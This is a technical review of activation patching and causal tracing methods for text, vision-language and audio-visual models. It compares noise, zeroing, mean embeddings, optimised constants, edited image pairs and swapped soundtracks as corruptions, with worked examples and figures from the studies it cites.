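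Methods that don't use noise also give some support to the results of Li and colleagues, who found that the last token's attention to the object increases sharply around layer 15. Basu and colleagues measured attention contributions on a different set of questions and found that layers 16 and 17 of LLaVA were the most active in passing information to the last token from the words that refer to the picture.

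Li and colleagues then used their trace to change LLaVA's behaviour by copying the last token's middle-layer outputs into later layers, weighted by the recovery rates. This raised accuracy on a set of difficult questions about objects from 78.96% to 85.17%. Doing the same within the first ten layers gave 78.46%, and within the last ten 80.42%. These results support the importance of the middle layers. However, accuracy was still 84.42% without the weights, so the experiment is poor evidence that noise gave the right recovery rate for each layer.

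Jung and colleagues found nearly the same effects with noise and zeroing in Qwen2.5-Omni, but both corruptions give the model unusual input. If both disturb the model in the same way, their results will agree even if they are wrong. Agreement with a method that uses no corruption can therefore be more informative than agreement between the two.

### Unusual states without noise

An off-distribution state is one unlike any that arises when the model processes ordinary input. Noise is an obvious source of such states, but patching can also create them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all ordinary states are two-dimensional and lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1)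 into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

A restored run makes a similar combination on a larger scale, taking some states from the clean input and the rest from the corrupted one. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" makes the corrupted run realistic, but the restored run still mixes states for two buildings in a way that no ordinary prompt would. Grant and colleagues measured the effects of three other common kinds of intervention on a model's states and found that all three produced states that differed from natural ones.

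They argue that off-distribution states are harmless if they differ from normal ones only in directions that later layers ignore. Such states cause trouble if they activate a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use, because a patch can then produce the right answer by the wrong mechanism. Conversely, noise seems to have hidden the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which do matter. So off-distribution states could make a component look either more or less important than it is.

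A patched state's distance from ordinary states is not proof that the patch worked through the right mechanism or the wrong one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this on four text models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all their ordinary prompts, so they knew which interventions relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", patches that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to produce states closer to ordinary ones than genuine successes did, by two common measures of distance.

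Their own test reruns the model with the patch in place, keeps later MLP neurons within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. In the unmodified models, this restriction never removed more than a typical lead from a successful patch of a complete state. This partly answers the worry about restored runs, at least for short text prompts.

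Liu and Chen's study is much weaker evidence about noise, because they patched between ordinary prompts and never used a noisy run. Their test also caught 80–94% of the successes that relied on hidden pathways when neurons were outside their usual range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unnatural.

Distance may matter even when both inputs are realistic. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared the effect of restoring a component in the corrupted run with the effect of damaging it in the clean run. The difference between the two is an interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

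Interaction = clean − restored − damaged + corrupted

Each term is the model's output in one run, and the damaged run is the clean run with one corrupted state inserted. In an invented example, the margins are +2 for the clean run, −1 for the restored run, 0 for the damaged run and −2 for the corrupted run. Restoring the component adds 1 to the margin and damaging it subtracts 2, so the interaction is 2 + 1 − 0 − 2 = 1.

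Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction. The limit is proportional to how far the change of input moves the component's output, multiplied by how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. Doubling both distances quadruples the limit if the later layers are equally nonlinear over the wider range.

They then ranked attention heads by both effects. In GPT-2 small, the rankings were almost identical when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural (rank correlation 0.996). For the sentences about John and Mary, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. All these prompts are ordinary English, so a realistic corruption can still give a poor estimate of what a component does in the clean run.

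They didn't test Gaussian noise, but noise of 3σ moves a word's vector about twice as far as a random replacement does, so it could produce large interactions even if it weren't off-distribution. Weaker noise would reduce this risk, but Meng and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of σ had too small a total effect to trace.

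## Is an average embedding a neutral replacement?

An average embedding does little harm when it replaces part of a picture, but there is much less reason to think it neutral when it replaces an entire soundtrack or video. Researchers use it to avoid the main problem with noise, which is that it can give the model values unlike any it normally receives. A fixed vector computed from other data contains no information about the clip, so it removes whatever distinguishes that clip from others. But it only partly avoids unfamiliar values, because the average of many vectors isn't a typical example of them.

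### Erasing an object from a picture

Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA 1.5 stores information about an object in the tokens that cover it. They replaced those tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 ImageNet photographs and checked whether the model still reported the object. Models sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, so the researchers first masked each object with noise in the photograph itself and kept only the photographs in which the model then failed to identify it.

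Replacing the object's tokens (12.6 of 576 on average) removed the object from a third of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well (33.4 in total) raised this to 72%. Replacing 40 random tokens removed the object from 2% of descriptions, and replacing the 40 tokens that a gradient-based method rated most important removed it from 49%. Results were similar when Neo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about the object and questions such as "What is on the bed?"

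These figures probably come from few photographs. Although 4,318 passed the filters, the percentages for LLaVA 1.5's descriptions are all multiples of 1/39 or, for random tokens, 1/41. The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, seem more reliable because its yes-or-no percentages are consistent with a sample of 488. Replacing the object and its adjacent tokens changed 86% of its correct answers from "yes" to "no", while replacing 40 random tokens changed none and replacing 250 changed only 1.8%. If the average embedding seriously disrupted the model, replacing 250 tokens with it should have changed more answers.

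Two studies from 2026 reuse the method with an average embedding taken over ImageNet's validation set. In one of them, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) studied how models draw a box around an object. Replacing the object's tokens, which cover about 8% of the picture, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's success rate from 35.3% to 5.9%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 35.1%.

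In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model must locate objects precisely to say, for example, which one is on the left. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing one object's tokens cut the success rate for drawing a box around it from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the two objects' positions fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. They concluded that spatial reasoning doesn't need precise localisation.

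That conclusion assumes that the average tokens don't show where the object was. A patch of identical tokens in the shape of the missing object might show its rough position, which is often enough to tell left from right. The random tokens that Liu and colleagues used as a control are scattered, so they don't test this possibility. Information about the object may also survive in neighbouring tokens, because the image encoder mixes content from different patches. When Liu and colleagues extended the replacement by one token in every direction, accuracy on the position questions fell to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for random tokens.

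### The average is shorter than the vectors it replaces

According to both 2026 studies, the average preserves "domain-consistent embedding statistics". Neo and colleagues specifically wanted to preserve the tokens' length, or norm, because visual tokens are typically much longer than text tokens. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that audio and video tokens are also longer than text tokens when they enter the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. Length is therefore worth preserving in audio-visual models too, but averaging doesn't preserve it.

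Let **x** be a token's vector and **m** the mean over many tokens. Write **x** = **m** + **d**, where the deviations **d** average to zero. Then:

|**x**|² = |**m**|² + 2**m**·**d** + |**d**|²

The middle term averages to zero, and the average of |**d**|² is the total variance *V*, the sum of the variances in all dimensions. The average squared length of a token is therefore |**m**|² + *V*, while the squared length of the mean is only |**m**|². The two are equal only if all tokens are identical, in which case replacing a token with the mean would change nothing.

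For example, suppose half of the tokens are (3, 4) and half are (3, −4). Each has length 5, but their mean is (3, 0), which has length 3, so |**m**|² is 9 and *V* is 16. The table compares the mean with other replacements, using the square root of the average squared length or distance.

| Replacement | Squared length | Length in the example | Squared distance from the original | Distance in the example |
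|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | \|**m**\|² + *V* | 5 |
| Mean | \|**m**\|² | 3 | *V* | 4 |
| Another token, drawn at random | \|**m**\|² + *V* | 5 | 2*V* | 5.7 |
| Original plus noise of three standard deviations | \|**m**\|² + 10*V* | 13 | 9*V* | 12 |

The mean embedding is closer to the original token embeddings, on average, than any other fixed vector, which supports using it instead of zero. It is also far closer than a noised embedding. But the mean doesn't have a typical norm, whereas the embedding of a random token from another input does, even though that embedding is further from the original.

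How much shorter the mean is depends on how similar the token embeddings are. If they all have the same length, the mean's length as a fraction of theirs is the square root of the average cosine similarity between two random token embeddings. With a similarity of 0.81, the mean is 90% as long as a token embedding, and with a similarity of 0.25 it is half as long. A researcher can easily measure this before running an experiment.

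The mean's shorter length may matter less than it seems, because LLaVA and Qwen2.5-Omni rescale each hidden state to a standard length before attention and before the MLP. In the example, rescaling to length 1 turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8) and the mean (3, 0) into (1, 0). The mean now has the same length as the real tokens, but its first coordinate, which represents what all the tokens share, is larger than in any of them. In LLaVA, the average token might therefore look more like a generic piece of photograph than any piece of a real photograph does.

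The hidden state itself keeps its original length, and each layer adds its output to that state. In the example, an output of length 3 would be as long as the mean embedding but only 60% as long as a real token's embedding. Early layers could therefore change the mean embedding's direction more than a real token's. Multiplying the mean by 5/3 would give it the length of a real token's embedding, but its direction would still be unusual.

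### The same vector at every position

The object-removal experiments always left much of the picture intact. Neo and colleagues replaced at most 250 of 576 tokens (43%), and Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced at most 48% in their random controls. Both groups damaged a clean run to test whether the model needed certain tokens. Jung and colleagues instead replaced the encoder outputs for an entire modality to create a corrupted run for causal tracing. The object-removal results provide little evidence about how a model responds when no normal token of that modality is left.

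Replacing 48% of the tokens already affected some tasks more than others. In InternVL-3.5, a newer image-and-text model, replacing random tokens lowered accuracy at listing the objects in a picture from 83.3% to 81.7%, but lowered success at drawing boxes from 72.6% to 59.0%. Some of the loss in box drawing must come from replacing parts of the objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also found that the projected tokens carry strong signals about the picture's four corners, which the language model may use to work out where rows begin and end. An average token erases these signals along with the picture's content.

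Replacing every token in a modality with the same vector also changes how much attention that modality receives, though this is inferred from how attention works, not measured. Suppose a text token can attend to ten audio tokens and one other text token. The other text token and one audio token each have an attention score of 3, and the remaining nine audio tokens score 0. The audio tokens then receive 59% of the attention. Their average score is 0.3, or 0.5 if rescaling lengthens the mean by the factor of 5/3 from the earlier example. If all ten score 0.5, they receive 45%. The share falls because exponentiating the scores gives extra weight to high-scoring tokens, and identical tokens all score the same, apart from effects of position.

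Mean embeddings might also change how sink tokens form. In Suharitdamrong and colleagues' analysis, one token with a very large norm appears in the system prompt by layer 15, and others appear in the video at layer 31. Corrupting the clip can't affect the first, because the system prompt comes before the clip and can't attend to it. The video sinks are mostly the first tokens of frames, so position seems to matter. They might form even if all video tokens started out identical, but nobody appears to have checked this.

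This wouldn't directly explain why object tokens overtook sinks under mean replacement in Jung and colleagues' audio-dominant clips. Those sinks were video tokens computed from intact frames, so any change in them would have to come from attending to the averaged audio tokens.

Another way to remove a whole picture is to leave its tokens in place and replace their keys and values in selected attention heads. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) did this with means in ten models in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They preferred means to zeros because zero is arbitrary and might create unnatural inputs. When the models were asked to identify the main object, replacing the keys and values in any one head had little effect. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

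Kim and colleagues then replaced many heads at once, in different combinations, and fitted a linear model that gave each head a fixed contribution to the answer's logit. The linear fit explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model they tested. This is mildly reassuring about using means, because the fit would have been worse if replacing particular combinations of heads had caused erratic disruption. However, their method lets the image tokens interact normally, which an average embedding at the input does not.

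### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson turned the search for a neutral replacement into an optimisation problem. Let M(x) be the model's output for input x, and M(x, a) its output when a researcher sets some component to the fixed value a. The component could be an attention head, for example, or the embedding of a word. The optimal constant is:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(M(x, a), M(x))

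The loss measures how far the new output is from the original, and it is averaged over the inputs for a chosen task. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. This includes replacements drawn at random, because their expected loss is an average over the possible draws, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Zero, the mean and a value from a random other input are all independent of the input, so their average loss is at least as high as that of a*.

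Li and Janson distinguish deleting information from inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Deleting the component's information should leave the classifier at 50–50, a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's value for the other input makes the classifier assign probability 1 to the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the original information, so any loss above that of the optimal constant, the fixed replacement value with the lowest expected loss, must come from spoofing. The optimal constant may cause some spoofing too.

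The mean is the optimal constant if the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error. Transformers don't meet the linearity condition, and the rescaling step alone is enough to violate it. In the two-vector example, averaging the rescaled tokens gives (0.6, 0), while rescaling the average token gives (1, 0).

Li and Janson measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small by replacing each of its 156 attention heads and MLPs in turn, on the sentences about John and Mary, and recording how much the output changed. They also compared the resulting ranking of components with the ranking from swapping in unrelated names.

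| Replacement | Average loss | Rank correlation with swapping names |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Value from another prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Mean replacement caused less loss than zeroing, and its ranking of the components was much closer to the name swap's. But for the median component, the optimal constant caused only a third as much loss as the mean, so a better constant would have avoided about two-thirds of the apparent importance under mean replacement. The test also favoured the mean, because Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts from the same task, mostly with a separate mean for each token position. A single average from unrelated photographs would probably fit less well.

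Values the model had produced for other prompts did more harm than the mean, so a value can be realistic on its own without being a neutral replacement. The prompts had different sentence structures, and a value taken from one often conflicted with the surrounding words in another.

The mean also did badly when Li and Janson kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 connections between components and replaced the values passing through the rest. The best set of connections had a 62% lower loss with optimal constants than with means.

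### Tracing with a trained constant

Li and Janson traced GPT-2 XL by replacing the subject's words with a constant, which they trained on 60% of the factual prompts and tested on the other 40%. Tracing with this constant gave the higher attention peak described earlier and also identified individual layers. Restoring only attention layer 30, 32 or 34 at the last token recovered more than 8%.

Using the constant instead of noise also changed which subject tokens seemed to matter. When Li and Janson restored windows of five MLPs at all of the subject's tokens, recovery was 33.8% with noise and 35.2% with the constant. When they restored only the subject's last token, recovery was 19.3% with noise and 11.1% with the constant. The last token alone therefore gave 57% of the full-subject recovery with noise, but only 32% with the constant. Meng and colleagues had identified this token as the main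 site where the model recalls a fact. Li and Janson's result suggests that earlier subject tokens matter more than tracing with noise had indicated.

The experiment compared the constant only with noise, so it doesn't show how an average embedding would have performed. It also used a separately trained constant for each set of restored states, so two sets don't share the same corrupted run. This is fine for estimating how much a given set can recover under favourable conditions, but it makes rankings of the sets harder to interpret.

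Li and Janson acknowledge that a trained constant might also produce the right answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. To check this, they kept random sets of connections in GPT-2 small and trained constants for the rest. The average loss was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for connections selected for the task, so constants alone were not enough to recreate the behaviour. They cut training short, but a smaller test suggested that longer training would have made little difference to the random sets.

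*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a version of optimal ablation that starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The training minimises error on the task's correct answers instead of distance from the model's original output. The resulting constant may therefore correct the model's mistakes as well as limit the damage from ablation, which would make a component that causes mistakes look harmful.

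For multimodal models, the closest comparison is between replacements for whole pictures. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) presents a method for finding the regions of a picture that an answer depends on. The method needs a reference picture with little visual information, and the paper compares a blurred copy, an all-zero input and random noise. The blurred copy gave the best balance and disturbed the input distribution least, but it still contains the picture's colours and rough layout. The comparison didn't include an average embedding or a trained constant.

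Researchers don't seem to have trained an optimal constant for an audio-visual model yet. If they do, the choice of training clips will matter a lot. In audio-dominant clips, the picture supports a different answer from the sound, so training a constant to reproduce the clean answers could lower the loss by making the model rely less on the picture. That constant would be a misleading replacement for a missing soundtrack, because a model without sound should rely on the picture more. Training on ordinary clips, where sound and picture usually agree, would make this problem less likely.

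## Do realistic substitute inputs trace something different?

Realistic substitutes show where a model carries the difference between two inputs. This is narrower than what zeroing, noise and mean embeddings show, which is the effect of having a soundtrack or a picture at all. The results can still agree. In one study of image-and-text models, noise and carefully edited pictures gave nearly the same layer for where the answer reaches the last token. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test for sound.

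Counterfactual replacement swaps all or part of the input for a realistic alternative that calls for a different answer. Ideally, the two inputs differ in only one relevant respect. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, for instance, tests whether a model can tell if a speaker is male or female, and uses silence in the corrupted run. The two runs then differ in the speaker's sex, the words, the accent and whether anyone is speaking. Patching a state that encodes only that someone is speaking could therefore help restore the answer. If the corrupted run instead used a man reading the same sentence as the woman in the clean run, that state would be much the same in both runs, and patching it would have almost no effect.

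### One difference at a time

Such pairs are easy to write for text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Rome is the capital of" with "Paris is the capital of" and follows both with the same list of allowed answers, so only the city differs.

In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) edited a small region of an image and kept the user's request the same. In one pair of images, a traffic light turns red, which changes whether it is safe to cross the road.

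For sound, Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same or nearly the same words with different emotions. They copied one late-layer state, at the position where the model answers, between runs on happy and sad recordings in both directions, and did the same for neutral and angry ones. In four audio models, all 16 patches moved the answer in the expected direction, by about 0.4 to 5.2 logits. The wording can hardly explain these shifts, since it matched or nearly matched within each pair. However, they had chosen the layer beforehand because the model's own output weights best separated the emotions there. The test therefore shows that this state can steer the answer, but not where the emotion first reaches the text.

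Changing how the substitute input differs from the original can completely change the trace. *Who Says What* tests audio-visual models on purpose-made videos in which four animals each name a country. The models complete sentences such as "Japan is said by the". In one video, the rabbit says "Egypt" first and the tiger says "Japan" last. Swapping when the two speak doesn't change the right answer, "tiger". But if the attention outputs at the word "Japan" encode when it was spoken, copying them from the reordered video into the original run should move the answer towards "rabbit", because they would point to the first speaker, who is the rabbit in the original video.

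This swap had its strongest effect at the word "Japan", in the middle-to-late layers. Exchanging the animals' places on the screen had its strongest effect at the last token in late layers, and replacing the tiger with a new animal had its strongest effect at the last token in the deepest layers. Silencing the soundtrack would have removed the words and their order together. The experiment also shows that a useful substitute doesn't have to change the answer. The total effect of the first two swaps should be close to zero, so a recovery rate would make little sense for them. The researchers instead measured how far the patch moved the margin between the two animals. They had to name the other three speakers in the prompt because the models often failed otherwise.

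As with the prompts about Merkel and Biden, a trace can't detect what the two runs share. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) compares an audio model's runs on the same recording. In one run the model favours the answer supported by the sound, and in the other it favours the answer supported by a conflicting text. The audio tokens have the same states in both runs, so patching them never rescued the audio-supported answer, and the paper uses this result as a control. Patching the answer position had an average rescue rate of 0.81.

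### Semantic image pairs

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, proposed NOTICE, a method for getting image pairs without editing. It takes photographs from labelled datasets and pairs two that differ in one labelled respect. For example, it pairs a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass, a modern building with an ancient one, or a happy face with an angry one. The backgrounds may differ too, which the researchers accept because image encoders are robust to small changes in an object's surroundings.

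They traced BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" Each of the three tasks had 500 questions, all of which BLIP had answered correctly. This requirement was highly selective for the task with puppies and goats, where BLIP gave exactly the right wording only 16.1% of the time. In a separate test, they left the picture unchanged and replaced both options in the question with wrong ones from another question.

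Golovanevsky and colleagues then restored one attention head at a time, looking for heads whose effect was consistently at least two standard deviations above the average. BLIP had three among the heads that let text tokens read the picture:

- Head 0 in layer 3 stood out whether they had corrupted the picture or the question. It links a noun to the part of the picture that shows the object.
- Head 3 in layer 5 stood out only for corrupted pictures. In two of the tasks, it directs attention away from the object.
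- Head 11 in layer 0 stood out only for corrupted questions. It shifts attention away from a few patches that otherwise receive extremely high scores.

In LLaVA, the paper's main text lists seven heads that matter for both corruptions, all of which spread attention away from such extreme patches. The list isn't entirely reliable, since a table names a different head in layer 28 and the appendix counts six heads. The descriptions of what the heads do come from looking at attention maps, which is weaker evidence than the patching used to identify the heads.

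The effect of patching heads in LLaVA depended heavily on the position. Patching heads at the correct option in the question changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, while patching some heads at the part of the prompt template that introduces the model's reply changed it by as much as 0.4.

The researchers also infer that BLIP relies more on the picture than on the question, because restoring heads had up to about three times as much effect when the picture had been swapped as when the options had. But they didn't divide by the total effect, so the difference may only reflect that swapping the picture changed the answer more.

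The comparison with Gaussian noise covers whole attention layers and MLPs, not individual attention heads. In BLIP, tracing with image pairs showed effects of MLPs in the early and middle layers, while tracing with noise highlighted only the last layer. Pairs made by repainting part of a photograph with the image generator Stable Diffusion gave maps similar to those from the real photographs. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because studies of text models have repeatedly found that middle layers matter.

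That is a reason to expect effects in the middle layers, but it doesn't show that the map from image pairs is the correct one for BLIP. The paper compares heat maps without summary statistics and doesn't give the noise level. The maps show changes in probability, so if the noise made the right answer very unlikely, moderate effects in the middle layers could have been too small to see. It's also unknown whether tracing with noise would have identified the same three heads.

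The result helps explain why Palit and colleagues, using noise, found little effect before the last layer of BLIP's question encoder. With a semantic pair, the text tokens also attend to the goat in every layer, yet restoring middle layers still had an effect. Repeated exposure to the corrupted picture therefore can't fully explain their result, unless noise overwrites restored states more thoroughly than another photograph does.

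### Edited pictures and noise on the same models

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues report numbers for both methods. They asked three models whether a picture and a request were safe together, and read the verdict from the logits of "Yes" and "No". For each model, they traced only those of the 60 image pairs in which it judged both versions correctly, a total of 66 across the three models. They then added noise to all visual tokens of the unsafe pictures, using three draws per picture and a standard deviation three times that of the tokens' embeddings.

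The noise changed the verdict from unsafe to safe at least once for only 28 of the 66 pairs. To locate the verdict, the researchers defined the handoff layer as the first layer where restoring the last token recovers more than half of the verdict on average.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| Image pairs judged correctly | 28 | 15 | 23 |
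| Pairs whose verdict noise changed | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Noisy runs with a changed verdict | 16 of 84 | 21 of 45 | 25 of 69 |
| Median change in logit difference, edited picture | 8.6 | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| Median change in logit difference, noise | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Handoff layer, safe states into unsafe run | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Handoff layer, unsafe states into safe run | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Handoff layer, clean states into noisy run | 45 | 19 | 24 |
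| Recovery from the edited region, image pairs | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Recovery from the edited region, noise | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The handoff layers found with noise are within two layers of the main result for image pairs. It is fairer to compare restoring a noisy run with patching unsafe states into the safe run, because both produce the unsafe verdict. These two tests never differ by more than one layer.

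*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* found that noise of this size reduced accuracy to chance, so it isn't generally weak. The two results are compatible, because a model that calls every noisy picture unsafe would keep all its original unsafe verdicts and still be right only half the time on a balanced set.

A weak contrast can give the same location as a strong one because the verdict reaches the last token abruptly. With edited inputs, restoring that token recovered 1–3% of the verdict on average before the handoff layer and 91–96% from that layer on. Suppose the last token has received 3% of the logit difference between two inputs at layer 17 and 90% at layer 19. Patching then adds 0.24 logits at layer 17 and 7.2 at layer 19 if the inputs differ by 8 logits, or 0.09 and 2.7 if they differ by 3. In both cases, recovery crosses 50% between the same two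 layers.

In both contrasts, the change in the picture, whether large or small, can also affect the verdict only through the last token, because the model produces its verdict there. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' partial patches suggest that the handoff layer is fairly stable. When they moved the last token's state only three quarters of the way towards its value in the other run, the handoff in Qwen2.5-VL-32B shifted by one layer.

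The agreement covers only the 62 of the 198 noisy runs in which the verdict changed. Nobody knows whether it would hold in the other 136, where small total effects would have made recovery rates unstable.

Agreement on a layer is also weak evidence about which visual tokens matter, because tokens matter to different degrees. Restoring the edited region recovered most in Qwen2.5-VL with image pairs but most in Gemma-3 with noise. Random tokens outside the region recovered at most 2% with image pairs and up to 14% with noise, as expected when noise damages every token. Jung and colleagues' comparison of sinks with objects in Qwen2.5-Omni concerns tokens, so the stable handoff layer gives it little support.

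### What a good pair costs

Minimal pairs take a lot of work to make. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' main benchmark has only 117 pairs, including the text pairs, and two people checked that each picture and each request was harmless on its own. A model also has to judge both versions correctly before there is a difference to trace, which left 15 image pairs for InternVL3.

The token positions also have to match. The 57 text pairs each differ in only one word, but depending on the model, four to seven of them had different lengths or differed in more than one token. Pictures of the same size are easier to match because the model cuts both into the same grid. Speech is harder because an angry sentence may be shorter than a neutral one. Peng and Nuchged avoid this problem by patching only the answer position, but then they can't tell which part of the recording mattered.

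Edits can also change more than intended. The image editor that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used altered pixels outside the target region, so they pasted only the edited region into the safe picture. The uncorrected pairs gave exactly the same handoff layers. Even with the corrected pairs, restoring all visual tokens outside the edited region recovered 30–42% of the verdict, because the vision encoder had spread the change. Golovanevsky and colleagues warn that generated pictures sometimes contain artefacts such as extra fingers.

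Finding the handoff layer may not require strictly local edits. On another benchmark, whose safe and unsafe pictures aren't edits of each other, the handoff layer was again within one layer of the original result in all three models. But these pictures have no edited region to trace.

### Swapped soundtracks

A substitute soundtrack introduces its own content. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* tests this by swapping the soundtracks within 25 pairs of ten-second clips, each clip showing a single event. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B mentioned the event from the new soundtrack in 26 of the 50 captions for swapped clips, usually alongside the visible event. The 4-billion-parameter video-SALMONN 2 Pro mentioned it in only two, while Ola-7B named only the heard event in 17 of 46. The strength of the same corruption can therefore differ greatly between models.

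When Qwen2.5-Omni 7B did name the heard event, audio positions contributed an average of 5.04 logits to those words and video positions contributed 0.09. In a causal trace, any unrestored audio tokens would keep adding this evidence for the wrong sound, probably more than silence would.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, swapped the soundtracks of video clips to separate a model's use of the audio from its guesses based on the picture. They prompted the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni to describe clips and had a language model score the descriptions. The descriptions scored 60% for sounds on matched clips and 23% on swapped ones. But when the researchers converted the hidden states of the audio tokens into words, those words scored 61.4% for covering the sounds in the swapped clips.

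They then used attention knockout to stop the generated words from attending to the audio. On matched clips, this lowered the score for sounds by only about 10%, apparently because the model could infer the sounds from the picture. Swapped clips revealed two effects that matched clips had hidden. The same cut lowered the score by up to half, and blocking attention to the video in the final layers raised it close to its level on matched clips. Blocking the video also helped in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and, less strongly, in MiniCPM-o 2.6.

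These swaps are nearly the opposite of minimal pairs. According to its supplement, *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* used written descriptions of the sounds and pictures to match each video with a dissimilar soundtrack, then kept the 250 least similar combinations. This makes the conflict clear, but a trace between the original and swapped versions would reflect every difference between the two recordings.

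*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison. It checks its readings of a model's hidden states by replacing the real recording with silence or with a mismatched recording of the same category, but its patching experiment uses only zeroed spectrogram features. No study seems to have run a causal trace with swapped soundtracks and compared the results with those from zeroing, noise and mean replacement on the same clips.

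Jung and colleagues' clips would suit such a comparison. For the squash clip, a recording of whistling might change the answer to "whistling", so IE-corrupt would track a different answer than it does under zeroing. The sound of a tennis match would be a better substitute, because the model answers "tennis" from the picture alone and both corrupted runs should therefore give that answer. If the new soundtrack had the same length, the video tokens would also keep their positions. Patching those tokens would then show how much of the difference between the sounds of squash and tennis they carry, instead of the difference between the sound of squash and silence.

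## How can one test whether a result depends on the corruption?

One can adjust several corruptions until they do about the same damage, then check whether the trace still differs between them. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this with blur, Gaussian noise and low light in seven image-and-text models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

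Bhutani and colleagues looked for the layer at which restoring the image tokens stops working. Restoring all of them in an early layer usually brings back the answer, because the text tokens can still get information from the restored image. Restoration works less well in a late layer, where the text tokens have already got information from the corrupted image. The paper defines the repair limit as the first layer where restoration recovers less than half as many answers as it does at the input to the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, this is around layer 10 of 32.

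Switching among the three corruptions changed any one model's repair limit by at most 1.44 layers on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, and by at most 1.10 layers on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations in everyday scenes. The seven models' average limits on MMBench ranged from 9.5 to 28.6 layers, so the limit depended much less on the corruption than on the model.

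### How Bhutani and colleagues matched the damage

They aimed for corruptions that lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. Each corruption came in eight strengths. For every combination of model, benchmark and corruption, they tried the four strongest on 200 questions and chose the mildest that reached the target. If none did, they used the strongest.

They then measured the drop on the full set of questions and called a combination matched if

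drop + 1.645 × standard error ≥ 15 points

Of 57 combinations, 47 passed, including all 21 on MMBench. The rule is fairly loose, since a drop of 12 points with a standard error of 2 passes (12 + 3.3 is 15.3), and so does a drop of 29. "Matched" therefore means only that the damage wasn't clearly too weak, and the amount could still differ. These differences don't seem to have mattered much. Across 42 combinations, an extra 10 points of damage moved the repair limit by an estimated 0.07% of the model's depth, and even the ends of the 95% interval correspond to less than 0.4 layers in a 32-layer model.

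Different corruptions also spoil the answers to different questions, so a shift in the repair limit could come from the questions rather than the corruptions themselves. Bhutani and colleagues repeated the comparison using only images whose answers all three corruptions spoiled. This left 25 to 106 images per model and benchmark, and the largest difference was 1.52 layers, almost the same as before.

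Several checks guarded against faulty patches. The states had to have the same shape in both runs, and the code that inserts them had to run during the forward pass. Zeroing the states at each location had to change at least one answer, which ruled out patching a part of the model that has no effect. Restoring all the states at the first location had to reproduce the clean answer.

The measured limits are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because the main experiment patched only eight layers per model and interpolated between them. LLaVA's limit, for example, fell between layers 8 and 12. When Bhutani and colleagues patched every layer near the limit, Gemma 4's average limit on MMBench moved from 28.6 to 26.4, a larger change than any difference they found between corruptions.

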